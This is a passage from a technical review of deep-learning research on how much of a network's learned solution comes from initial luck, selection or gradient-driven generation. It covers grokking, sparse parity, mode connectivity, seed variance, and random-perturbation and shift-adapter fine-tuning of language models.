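But the initial strengths only partly determine the outcome. When the researchers removed every frequency except the one that had become strongest in an earlier run, training brought other frequencies back from zero, and the network finished with four. When they kept the two strongest, the network solved the task with just those two. When they kept two random frequencies instead, the network struggled and ended up with at least three. Under the equations of He and colleagues, a frequency that starts at zero stays there, so the full network must have some interaction that those equations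 leave out.

The surviving frequencies also depend on each other. In a trained network, keeping only one frequency left the loss high, and the loss came close to zero only with three frequencies.

### Grokking and weight decay

Networks trained on part of the addition table often show grokking, or delayed generalisation. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest until around 10,000 passes over the data, when test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

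The generalising mechanism began to form well before test accuracy rose. Nanda and colleagues tracked the loss using only the five key frequencies, and separately the loss with those frequencies removed, and both were already changing steadily by then. They divide training into memorisation, formation of the circular solution, and a cleanup in which weight decay removes what the network had memorised. Test accuracy jumps during the cleanup. Without regularisation, their networks did not grok.

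He et al. saw something similar inside single neurons when they trained a network on 75% of the pairs. By the end of memorisation, each neuron already had a leading frequency mixed with smaller ones. The network was correct on the training pairs and on the same pairs in reverse order, which put test accuracy at about 70%, but it failed on every pair it had not seen in either order. Weight decay then removed the smaller frequencies while the leading one kept growing.

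Wang and colleagues describe weight decay as a survival threshold. Each frequency would take a certain time to grow explosively if there were no decay. With decay, the frequencies that would have taken too long shrink to zero. They tested different strengths of decay on data in which 10% of the training labels were random:

- With no decay, the network fitted all the training labels, including the random ones, and got no test examples right.
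- At 0.0001, it fitted almost all the training labels and also generalised.
- At 0.0005, it generalised and ignored the random labels.
- At 0.001, training did not converge.

In Ding and colleagues' experiments, all the frequencies survived without weight decay and the network failed to generalise. So removing the frequencies that lose the competition is part of how these networks reach a good solution. But weight decay does not use the labels, so it can favour the useful components only because the gradient keeps them growing.

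### Sparse parity

In sparse parity, each input is a string of $n$ bits with values +1 or −1, and the label is the product of $k$ of them, which the learner has to identify. A partly correct guess gives no hint, because it matches the label no more often than any other wrong guess. If the hidden bits are 3, 8 and 20, for example, the product of bits 3 and 8 matches the label exactly half the time. The learner therefore seems limited to trying combinations until one works.

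*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) found that SGD could nevertheless learn parities of up to 4 bits out of 30, using many kinds of network and fresh examples at every step. In most of the networks, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose suddenly.

Two results rule out random search as the explanation for the sudden rise, although random search would also produce one. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so some runs should succeed almost immediately. In a million training runs, none succeeded near the start. Runs from the same initial weights also took similar times even when the batches differed, so most of the variation came from the initialisation and little from the order of the examples.

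SGD instead follows a small difference in the gradient. Suppose a ReLU neuron has 51 incoming weights that all equal 1, so that it is active when most of the bits are +1. With four hidden bits, the average gradient is about 0.0011 in size for each of their weights and 0.00007 for each of the others. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. With fewer than about 380,000 examples, sampling noise would exceed the larger of these gradients. But each step moves the relevant weights slightly further on average, and the distance the weights have moved shows this progress while the accuracy is still flat.

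In this example the neuron starts with equal weights on every bit, so nothing in it could have favoured the hidden ones. Information about which bits are hidden comes entirely from the labels, through the gradient, which makes this a very clear case of generation.

### Width as a supply of lucky neurons

Luck matters much more when data are scarce. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, prove a limit that links four resources. Suppose a network has $r$ weights and trains for $T$ steps, and the gradient contains errors of up to $\tau$, which shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples. If

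$$\frac{r\,T}{\tau^2\,\delta} \le \frac{1}{2}\binom{n}{k}$$

then for some choice of hidden bits, training learns nothing at all with probability at least $1 - \delta$. To escape the limit, one needs a bigger network, more steps, more data or more luck, and an increase in one can make up for a shortage of another.

A wider network can learn from less data because it is more likely to contain neurons that need few examples. Suppose 4 of 100 bits are hidden and each neuron starts out connected to 25 random bits. About one neuron in 310 is connected to all four hidden bits. Under the theory's scaling, such a neuron needs about 1/64 as many examples to single out those bits as one connected to all 100. A network with 10 neurons probably has no such neuron, while one with 10,000 has around 30.

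Specifying which 4 of 100 input bits are relevant takes 21.9 bits of information. Selecting a neuron connected to all 4 supplies 8.3 of these, and choosing the right 4 of its 25 connections supplies the other 13.6. Selection among neurons therefore accounts for about 38% of what the network learns, and the gradient provides the rest by changing the selected neuron's weights.

Edelman and colleagues tested the trade-off in about 200,000 training runs, using networks of 10 to 100,000 neurons and datasets of 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed fewer examples and took fewer steps. Starting each neuron with only two connections worked best. But Barak and colleagues, who trained on unlimited fresh examples, found that extra width soon stopped reducing training time. Presumably ordinary neurons can also find the hidden bits when there is enough data, so lucky ones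 matter less.

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 examples whose labels depended on 3 hidden bits out of 40. The networks grokked. After test accuracy jumped, six neurons determined every prediction in three of the runs, and eight did in the other two. These neurons had been about the same average size as the others until shortly before the jump, then grew rapidly while the rest decayed.

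A network can solve the task with eight neurons, one for each combination of three bits, and Merrill and colleagues found a solution with six. They suspect that the networks learned versions of these two designs. A four-neuron solution also exists, but none of the five runs produced it. The seed changed how many neurons the solution used, and presumably which ones, but not the function the network computed.

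### From small tasks to larger networks

These experiments are informative because researchers could list the candidates before training: 11 or 29 frequencies, or every set of $k$ bits. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so nobody can measure how strong its eventual features were at initialisation. The equations also depend on special conditions. Those of He and colleagues assume small weights and training on the whole addition table, and the competition Pinson described became less distinct with ordinary starting weights and only 2,000 images.

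Modular addition probably exaggerates the role of luck in what a network learns, because all its frequencies are equally good. As in the squared-weight model, a head start matters much less when one candidate is clearly more useful than another. Parity is the extreme case, since only one set of bits works. Luck still affects how much time and data the network needs, and whether it succeeds, but every network that succeeds finds the same bits.

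Some evidence suggests that the benefit of width carries over to real data. Edelman and colleagues trained networks on 16 standard classification tasks with tabular data, where many columns may be irrelevant, as in parity. Wider networks almost always generalised better, even on small samples. Starting each neuron with few connections helped on some tasks, especially when there were few examples, and some of the resulting networks beat carefully tuned random forests, a standard method for such data. Edelman and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and the results don't establish that lucky neurons caused the accuracy gains.

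## Mode connectivity and when a training run settles on its solution

Even without a list of candidates, researchers can train a large network several times and compare the results. If training chooses among alternatives, the comparison should suggest how many distinct ones there are. Splitting a run into two copies partway through should show when the outcome becomes fixed.

### Low-loss curves between trained networks

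Two networks that start from different random weights usually end up far apart, and the straight line between them passes through networks with high error. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained the convolutional network VGG-16 twice on CIFAR-10. Halfway along the line between the two trained networks, test error was 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. Each trained network therefore seemed to lie in its own isolated region of low error.

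They then looked for a detour, the simplest of which has two straight segments joined at a bend. They held the two trained networks fixed, repeatedly picked a random point on the path, and moved the bend in the direction that lowered the loss at that point. Across a range of architectures, this produced paths along which training loss and test error hardly changed.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found such paths independently. Their method, borrowed from chemistry, strings a chain of networks between the two ends like an elastic band, and each network moves to lower its loss at right angles to the chain. They concluded that trained networks are better seen as points in one connected low-loss region than as the bottoms of separate valleys. This went beyond Cooper's theorem, which gives the dimension of the zero-loss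 surface but does not guarantee that the surface is connected.

The networks in this region do not all compute the same function. In Draxler's experiments, the test images that two connected networks misclassified overlapped by at most 70%. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of pairs of networks, which reduces errors only if the two make different mistakes. On CIFAR-100, pairing one end of a path with a point 40% of the way along it worked as well as pairing the two ends.

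### The barrier on a straight line

Straight lines are a stricter test. The loss barrier between two networks with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ is the largest rise in loss along the line between them, compared with a weighted average of the losses at its ends:

$$B(w_A, w_B) = \max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} \Big[ L\big(\lambda w_A + (1-\lambda) w_B\big) - \lambda L(w_A) - (1-\lambda) L(w_B) \Big]$$

The networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero.

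A large barrier can separate two networks that compute the same function. For example, a network might have one input $x$ and two ReLU neurons whose outputs it adds. In network A, the first neuron has an incoming weight of 1 and the second has −1, so the output is $|x|$. In network B, the neurons are swapped, and the output is still $|x|$. Averaging the weights of A and B gives both neurons an incoming weight of 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. If the training inputs are 1 and −1 and the correct answer is 1 for both, the sum of squared errors is 0 for A and B but 2 for the averaged network, so the barrier is 2.

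A spare third neuron with an outgoing weight of zero makes a low-loss curve possible:

1. Give the spare neuron an incoming weight of 1 and gradually transfer the first neuron's outgoing weight to it.
2. The first neuron now has no effect, so change its incoming weight to −1 and transfer the second neuron's outgoing weight to it.
3. Change the second neuron's incoming weight to 1 and transfer the spare neuron's outgoing weight to it.

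The output is $|x|$ throughout, and the first two neurons end up swapped. Draxler and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding neurons removed the high barriers between networks with three hidden neurons.

### When the outcome becomes fixed

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for $k$ steps, made two copies, and finished training them with different data orders and random image alterations. They then measured how much the error rose along the straight line between the copies' trained weights, and called the network stable at step $k$ if the error rose by less than two percentage points.

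| Network and data | Stable after this many passes over the data | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 0 | 0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 2.6 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 18 | 20% |

Except in the small MNIST network, copies that split at the start ended with a barrier between them so high that the networks in the middle were no better than guessing. The initial weights therefore did not determine which valley the run would end in. The stable point was the same when Frankle and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 copies a full-length training run after the split, so the shorter time that copies that split later have to drift apart does not explain the result.

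Frankle and colleagues found that very sparse lottery tickets matched the full network's accuracy only if they were themselves stable to changes in data order. With standard settings, a ResNet-20 ticket rewound to the initial weights was unstable and ended 3.2 points less accurate than the full network. With a lower learning rate, it was stable and lost no accuracy. In the larger networks, tickets became stable and started to match the full network when they were rewound to a point early in training.

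Even with the same data order, a tiny change to the weights can lead a run to a different solution. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of ResNet-20 on identical batches after slightly perturbing one of them. Changing a single weight at the start could produce a barrier between the trained copies. The same small changes had much less effect when made after 0.5% of training, and halfway through training it took a perturbation about a tenth as large as the initial weights to produce any barrier. Wider, shallower networks and a more gradual increase in the learning rate reduced this sensitivity but did not eliminate it.

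These runs pass the intervention test, but a single altered weight doesn't contain a solution, so the test doesn't identify a candidate solution. The timing is also compatible with generation. ResNet-20 had gone through all the training images about five times by the time its valley was fixed, which is plenty of time for the labels to shape its features.

### One solution with its neurons relabelled?

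Networks A and B differ only in the order of their hidden neurons. Reordering these neurons along with their weights doesn't change the function the network computes, a property called permutation symmetry. A network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons each has more than $10^{3{,}498}$ such reorderings.

In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021), Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured that this symmetry accounts for the barriers. If networks are wide enough, they proposed, one could reorder the neurons of most SGD solutions so that no barrier remains between the solutions. If so, the random seed would mostly determine which neuron performs which function. They compared barriers between independently trained networks with barriers between randomly reordered copies of a single network, and found them similar both before and after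 a search for better orderings. This evidence is indirect, because the two kinds of barrier could be equally high for different reasons.

Actually removing the barrier requires finding a good ordering. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed three ways to match the neurons of two networks:

- Activation matching pairs neurons that respond similarly to the training data.
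- Weight matching pairs neurons with similar weights and needs no data. Finding the best pairing for all layers together is computationally intractable, so the method improves one layer at a time, which takes seconds to minutes.
- The slowest method uses the training loss of the averaged network to adjust the pairing.

All three methods eliminated the barrier on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, weight matching eliminated it between very wide residual networks but not between networks of standard width. On ImageNet, matching cut the barrier by 67%. A failed search is only weak evidence that no ordering would remove the barrier, because there are too many orderings to check. Kwok and colleagues found that weight matching did not lower the barriers between their perturbed copies, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions. But they used a standard ResNet-20, and the conjecture is about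 wide networks.

Connecting pairs of networks does not show that all of them are the same solution. If they were, one reordering of each network should line it up with all the others. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that existing evidence covered only pairs, so the reordering that connects network B to network A might not connect it to network C. In the paper's experiments with three networks, barriers fell as the networks got wider.

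Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have more symmetries than other networks. Their layers pass along a shared list of numbers, and in many designs one can rotate this list as if it were a point in space, then adjust the weights so that the output stays the same. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, aligned independently trained models with and without such rotations. These are the loss barriers on test data:

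| Model and data | No alignment | Reordering only | Reordering and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformer, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Image transformer, CIFAR-100 | 2.46 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2, books | 4.35 | 1.58 | 0.41 |

The alignments leave each model's function unchanged, but Theus and colleagues found them by minimising the loss of networks between the two models. A rotation in the language model's 512 dimensions has about 131,000 adjustable numbers, which gave the search many ways to find a low-loss path. Alignment has since worked for other designs. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports linear connections between independently trained models that use only some of their component "experts" to process each input.

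### When different solutions share a network

A low barrier doesn't necessarily mean that two networks have learned the same thing. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged very wide networks without matching their neurons. A VGG-11 widened by a factor of 16 lost 1.3 points of accuracy at the midpoint, and a ResNet-20 widened by a factor of 32 lost 2.7. Accuracy stayed high even when they randomly shuffled the neurons before averaging.

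A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has four ReLU neurons. Network A uses the first two to compute $|x_1|$, and network B uses the other two to compute $|x_2|$. All the unused weights are zero. Averaging halves every weight, incoming and outgoing, so the averaged network computes

$$\tfrac14 |x_1| + \tfrac14 |x_2|$$

The average retains both functions at a quarter of their original strength. Ito and colleagues found a similar pattern in wide trained networks. Each network's weights responded only weakly to the other's signals, so the average behaved like an ensemble of the two. The weaker output did not change the predicted labels, but the loss barrier came close to zero only after they rescaled the output.

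The neurons that a search pairs up may not perform the same function either. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) looks for neuron orderings that keep the two networks' computations from interfering, so that both fit into a narrower network. The merged network's predictions again approximated those of an ensemble.

According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026), layers in independent runs often learn essentially the same features, and the random initialisation determines which neuron learns which. The paper analyses networks in which some weights are fixed, so that a given feature requires larger weights in one neuron than in another. If the difference is large enough on the inputs the layer receives, the architecture determines the assignment instead of the initialisation. Separate runs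 then put the same features in the same neurons, and one can average the networks without first aligning them.

### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

Networks with similarly low loss on the usual data can behave very differently on other data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random initial weights of a new output layer and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second does not follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

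Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, measured the barriers between these copies on ordinary sentences. The copies formed two groups, with low barriers within each group and higher ones between them. Models in the smaller group mostly ignored word order and tended to answer yes when the two sentences contained the same words. Models in the larger group were more sensitive to grammar. The groups differed somewhat in ordinary accuracy, so the standard test partly revealed the difference. Juneja and colleagues found similar groups on two other language tasks.

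More training did not generally move models into the better group. On a duplicate-question task, some runs near the boundary drifted towards the larger group, while those near the centre of either group moved further into it. So models fine-tuned from the same starting point can end up in different loss valleys, even when that starting point is a fully pretrained model. Longer pretraining doesn't always help. On two of their BERT tasks, Kwok and colleagues found higher barriers between models fine-tuned from the final pretraining checkpoint than between models fine-tuned from a much earlier one.

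*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) reports experiments that deliberately produced models that differed in how they classified images. The images contained an artificial cue to the correct label, and some models came to rely on it while others did not. Curved low-loss paths between the two kinds of model were easy to find, but the search found no straight ones, even after reordering the neurons. Models connected by a curved low-loss path can therefore solve a task in quite different ways.

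Differences in test scores can also exaggerate how much the seed matters. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase-recognition task. For the smaller model, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited test set was only 0.21. Most of the variation came from which test examples each run got wrong. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so some of its seeds really were better than others.

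### Pretraining with different seeds

Repeating a full pretraining run is expensive, so the evidence from pretraining comes from fairly small language models. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training progressed very similarly across seeds and sizes, apart from a few outliers.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained from different seeds gave to each next word. The models agreed at first because their predictions were nearly uniform. They then rapidly became more alike, diverged sharply, and, except for the smaller models, slowly converged again. This last phase was faster in larger models. The models agreed more on frequent words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words.

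Studies from 2026 also found that the effect of the seed depends on what one measures. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) reports that results on most grammatical patterns hardly changed across three seeds. The exceptions tended to be patterns the models had only partly learned, with accuracies around 75% where guessing gives 50%.

Two other studies tested whether a short first stage of training on artificial data helps a language model. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), which used models with 154 million weights, the same setup often produced a gain in one run and a loss in another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used a model with 3 billion weights. The direction of the effect was the same in all three seeds for every category of practical task, but on a grammar test the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain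 of 0.9. The studies differ in more than model size, so they do not establish that larger models are more consistent.

### Connectivity and the origin of a solution

In these experiments, chance events change the final weights a great deal but usually change ordinary accuracy little. We can't tell from either fact whether training selected or generated the solutions. In the two-weight model, for example, all solutions lie on one straight line, so the barrier between any two is zero, even though they disagree on new inputs. Guess and check produces the same distribution of solutions as gradient descent, so the barriers would be the same with either procedure.

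In real networks, connectivity depends on which solutions the optimiser finds. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a case in which two solutions fit the data but no reordering of neurons connects them by a straight line. They infer that the connectivity of trained networks comes from the training procedure and not from the architecture alone. But random sampling might also avoid such solutions if they occupy little of parameter space. Measuring the barriers between randomly sampled networks that fit the data would help settle this.

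Branching experiments have a different limitation. When two copies of a network train on the same labelled examples and end in different valleys, the cause is the order of the examples or a small perturbation, neither of which contains the answer to the task. If the valleys are equally good, which one the network lands in explains none of its ability, just as it does not matter which frequency a neuron learns in modular addition.

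For BERT, the choice of valley does matter, because it affects how the model treats word order. But choosing between two valleys supplies at most one bit of information, and describing either way of judging whether one sentence follows from another takes far more. Most of that information must come from the fine-tuning labels or the pretrained weights that all the copies shared.

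## Random search and small shifts around pretrained weights

Researchers can test how much of a fine-tuned ability the pretrained weights already supply by replacing gradient descent with guess and check during fine-tuning only. Guess and check cannot train a sizeable network from scratch, but Gan and Isola (2026) found in *Neural Thickets* that guessing small changes to a large pretrained language model works surprisingly well.

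### How common improvements are near the pretrained weights

Let $s(w)$ be the score of a model with weights $w$ on some task. Gan and Isola's solution density is the chance that a random change to the weights raises the score by at least a margin $m$:

$$\delta(m) = \Pr_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2 I)}\left[\, s(w + \epsilon) \ge s(w) + m \,\right]$$

In these measurements, each perturbed copy of a model had independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.005$ added to every weight. The models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, the share of 500 perturbed copies that did at least as well as the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. The share also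 rose with model size when copies had to beat the original by at least 5 percentage points.

We would expect a density near one half on any task if the score responded linearly to small changes, because whenever $\epsilon$ raised the score, $-\epsilon$ would lower it, and the two are equally likely. Ties also count as successes when $m = 0$. The low densities of the small models are more informative, because they mean that almost any change of this size hurts performance.

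Under the linear approximation, guessing is far less efficient than following the gradient. The best of 5,000 random draws typically scores about 3.7 standard deviations above the average. In a model with 7 billion weights, a step along the gradient would achieve the same gain while moving the weights only about 1/23,000 as far. Random search can work only because a tiny move in a useful direction is enough and the rest of the movement does little harm.

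Gan and Isola then asked whether the successful perturbations were better all round or only at particular tasks. They ranked 500 perturbed copies on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story ordering and chemistry, and computed

$$\mathcal{D} = 1 - \text{average correlation between the rankings on two tasks}$$

This measure is 0 if the same copies do best on every task and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. It rose with model size, and they concluded that the neighbourhood of a large model contains many different specialists. But noise in the test scores also raises the measure by lowering the correlations between rankings, and this effect could be stronger in large models if their perturbed copies differ less from one another.

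A toy experiment suggests that the specialists come from pretraining on varied data. Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves and then randomly perturbed its weights. After pretraining on several kinds of curve, the perturbed copies continued a test line in many different ways, some of them close to correct. Without pretraining, none came close. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already continued the line correctly, so perturbing it could not improve the result.

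### Guessing as a method of post-training

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method, RandOpt:

1. Add 5,000 different random perturbations to the pretrained weights.
2. Score each perturbed model on 200 training examples.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. Let all 50 answer each new question, and return the most common answer.

They compared it with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, at equal training compute. These are their accuracies for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model whose training data are public:

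| Task | Original | PPO | GRPO | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 64.8% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 85.0% |
| GSM8K | 82.9% | 88.4% | 87.0% | 89.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 60.6% | 63.1% | 63.5% | 73.7% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 65.9% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 75.1% |
| USPTO (types of chemical reaction) | 27.2% | 40.2% | 51.0% | 43.0% |

RandOpt did not always score highest. On the Python task, starting from the OLMo model without instruction tuning, it reached 40.5%, while PPO and GRPO reached about 58%. The comparison also favours RandOpt, because its answer to each question is chosen by a vote over 50 answers, while the other methods produce only one. When Gan and Isola also used a vote over 50 answers for PPO and GRPO, both reached about 79% on Countdown.

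The method needs a pretrained model. When it started from untrained networks, accuracy on Countdown stayed near zero at every network size. It did not help a pretrained GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights either, and large gains began at around 1.5 billion weights.

The perturbations are random and contain nothing about the task, so all the task information comes from the choice of which 50 to keep. That choice can supply at most

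$$\log_2 \binom{5000}{50} \approx 400 \text{ bits}$$

A model with 7 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 112 billion bits. Four hundred bits is about 50 characters of plain text, which is enough for a short instruction but not enough to teach arithmetic. The solution therefore passes the test of presence relative to the pretrained model, because 400 bits are enough to specify it.

Part of the effect of those bits is superficial. Gan and Isola broke down the results for a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on GSM8K. On 19.0% of the test questions, the original model had solved the problem but written the answer in a format that the checker rejected, and RandOpt corrected the format. On another 12.3%, RandOpt replaced a wrong answer with a right one. GRPO's gains on this test also came largely from formatting.

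### The same gains without changing any weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but disputed the explanation. They first showed that perturbing the whole network is unnecessary. On Countdown, perturbing a single component of the first layer block of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct gave at least 85% of the full gain.

They then left every weight alone. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and in these experiments it writes the token with the highest score. Dufour and colleagues made variant $i$ of the model by adding a random vector to the logits $\ell$:

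$$\ell_i = \ell + \sigma \epsilon_i$$

The vector $\epsilon_i$ stays the same at every step and for every question, so each variant is the original network with a fixed bias toward some tokens over others. The rest of the procedure is unchanged. The variants are scored, and the best 50 are kept to vote. The paper calls the general recipe perturb-select-vote.

On MATH-500, the original model scored 63.3%. Weight perturbations raised this to 80.7% with 5,000 draws, and output biases raised it to 81.3% with 1,000. In a matched comparison, where each method had 5,000 draws and used Gan and Isola's code, the two were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 pairs of model and task, and each was better on three. So the gains don't require experts near the pretrained weights.

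Voting alone explains much of the improvement. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and divides the rest equally among twelve wrong answers. A single answer is usually wrong, but the most common of 50 is right more than 99.9% of the time. Dufour and colleagues tested this with ordinary random sampling from the unmodified model and no selection. The results on Countdown, from the matched comparison, show where selection matters:

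| Model | Original | Weight perturbations | Output biases | Voting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.3% | 12.6% | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.5% | 33.2% | 40.4% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.7% | 53.5% | 57.1% | 56.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Voting uses no task labels, so the OLMo model's rise from 66.6% to 92.0% required no feedback. The critique therefore weakens the claim about nearby weights but strengthens the case that the ability was already present, since the right answers were already the model's most common ones across repeated attempts.

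On held-out Countdown questions, the selected variants scored barely higher than randomly chosen perturbations, averaging 69.7% against 69.4%, while the original model scored 67.7%. The best single variant had gained 11 points on the examples used to select it but only 2.4 on new ones, so most of its apparent improvement was due to chance.

In weaker models selection does help, though not always by improving the skill the task is meant to test. The chemistry task has ten reaction types, and always naming the most common one scores 31.9%. Two of the Qwen models started at about 7% or below and ended at exactly 31.9% with either kind of perturbation. Specifying one type out of ten takes 3.3 bits and no knowledge of chemistry.

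Dufour and colleagues also give a reason why the two kinds of perturbation behave alike. A small change to the weights changes the logits approximately linearly, and this approximation reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the model's preferred next token. But a weight change can shift the logits differently from one sentence to the next, while an output bias is constant. The linear analysis alone therefore doesn't establish that the two are equivalent, and the matched accuracies are better evidence that they are.

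They do not rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights. Their language experiments only cover models with up to 7 billion weights, and a more structured search might find single models that are much better than any random draw. Gan and Isola's density measurements also remain valid, because they concern individual perturbed models and involve no voting, but they don't show that the improved models have a new skill.

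### One constant vector per layer

Random search uses only a score for each candidate. Ordinary fine-tuning uses gradients and could in principle build much more, so it matters whether it does. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, examined LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune cheaply. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a low-rank matrix $\Delta W$ to add to it. If $z$ is the list of numbers that reaches the matrix for some input, and $\mu$ is its average over inputs, LoRA's contribution splits into two parts:

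$$\Delta W z = \underbrace{\Delta W \mu}_{\text{same for every input}} + \underbrace{\Delta W (z - \mu)}_{\text{depends on the input}}$$

Gröger and colleagues trained LoRAs on 17 question-answering and classification tasks with 18 models of up to 27 billion weights. Keeping only the constant part preserved 85% of the accuracy gain. The constant part is enough for most of the gain but not strictly necessary, because removing it still left 61% of the gain, or 84% with a gentler removal method.

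Gröger and colleagues then trained a constant shift directly, using a "shift adapter" that adds one learned vector after each layer. The vector is the same for every input and at every position in the text. Average accuracy was 0.620 for the original models, 0.745 with LoRA and 0.746 with the shift adapter. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, the shift adapter has about 40,000 trainable numbers and LoRA has 9.2 million. Because the shift is the same for every question, the frozen model must compute any difference between its answers to two questions. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the model already had the expertise and that the shift only activates it.

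As a contrast, the models were also fine-tuned on a letter cipher with an arbitrary key and a lookup table of arbitrary words, which pretraining could not have taught. The constant part of LoRA kept 84% of the gain on the cipher and 64% on the table, compared with 92% on simple transformations such as returning the last word of the input.

These differences are too small to distinguish old abilities from new ones, and a shift adapter trained directly on the cipher or the table learned it about as well as LoRA. One vector per layer could store about 200 table entries. So the success of a constant shift does not by itself show that the model already contained the answer.

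### Activated or memorised

Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a further test, which counts a capacity as activated if a constant shift also works on inputs outside the training data, and as memorised if the gain is limited to items seen in training. They trained shift adapters on only eight examples and compared the gains on new inputs with those from 80 examples. The adapters achieved 59% of the larger set's gain for styles such as answering in French or like a pirate, and 68% for the simple transformations. For the lookup table, which has 26 keys, the models answered 28% of questions correctly about the eight keys they had seen and 0.1% about the other 18.

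The test works well in these cases, but its result depends on what is held out. In another experiment, the input was a list of one to twelve invented words, and a random table assigned one of three answers to each possible length. The models could not have known this table, which takes $12 \log_2 3 \approx 19$ bits to specify. Yet the shift adapter was right on 93% to 100% of lists made of new words. The test would count this as activating an existing capacity, although pretraining had supplied only a way to represent the length of a list, and the table was learned in fine-tuning. The adapter passed because every length in the test lists had appeared in training. If some lengths had been missing, the shift would presumably have failed on them, as it did on the unseen keys.

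As a second check, Gröger and colleagues looked for such representations before any fine-tuning by training a linear readout to predict the answer from the original model's internal activity. Across six rules and four models, the shift adapter never learned a rule that the readout could not recover. Both methods stayed near the 33% expected from guessing on a rule that depended on the number of vowels, but a larger LoRA reached 55% and 52% on two of the models. That modest gain is a better candidate for generation, since fine-tuning apparently built something that neither a readout nor a constant shift could find.

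### What ease of adaptation shows

A model can learn something quickly without already knowing it. Gan and Isola themselves compare pretrained weights to those produced by meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt to a new task in a few further steps. Eight examples were enough to teach a model some entries of a lookup table, which nobody would say it already knew.

The amount of information in the feedback is a better guide to whether it supplied a capability than the number of steps or examples. If 400 bits of feedback, or none, produce a large improvement on thousands of varied problems, the feedback cannot have contained the method for solving them. Gan and Isola cite an extreme case: Morris and colleagues taught a model mathematical reasoning tasks by updating only 13 parameters, which hold 416 bits at 32 bits each. The argument is weaker for small gains, because a few hundred bits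 can specify an answer format, the most common label or a short table.

A failed random search is just as hard to interpret. Gröger and colleagues repeated the search with 300 perturbations at each of several noise levels, and none made any of the 18 models reliably answer in French. Yet the models are multilingual, and a trained shift does make them answer in French. The search succeeded more often for behaviours that tolerated larger errors in the size and direction of the shift. It found a successful perturbation in 17% of the most tolerant quarter of cases and in none of the least tolerant quarter. Random search can therefore miss an ability that a model has if too narrow a range of shifts brings it out.

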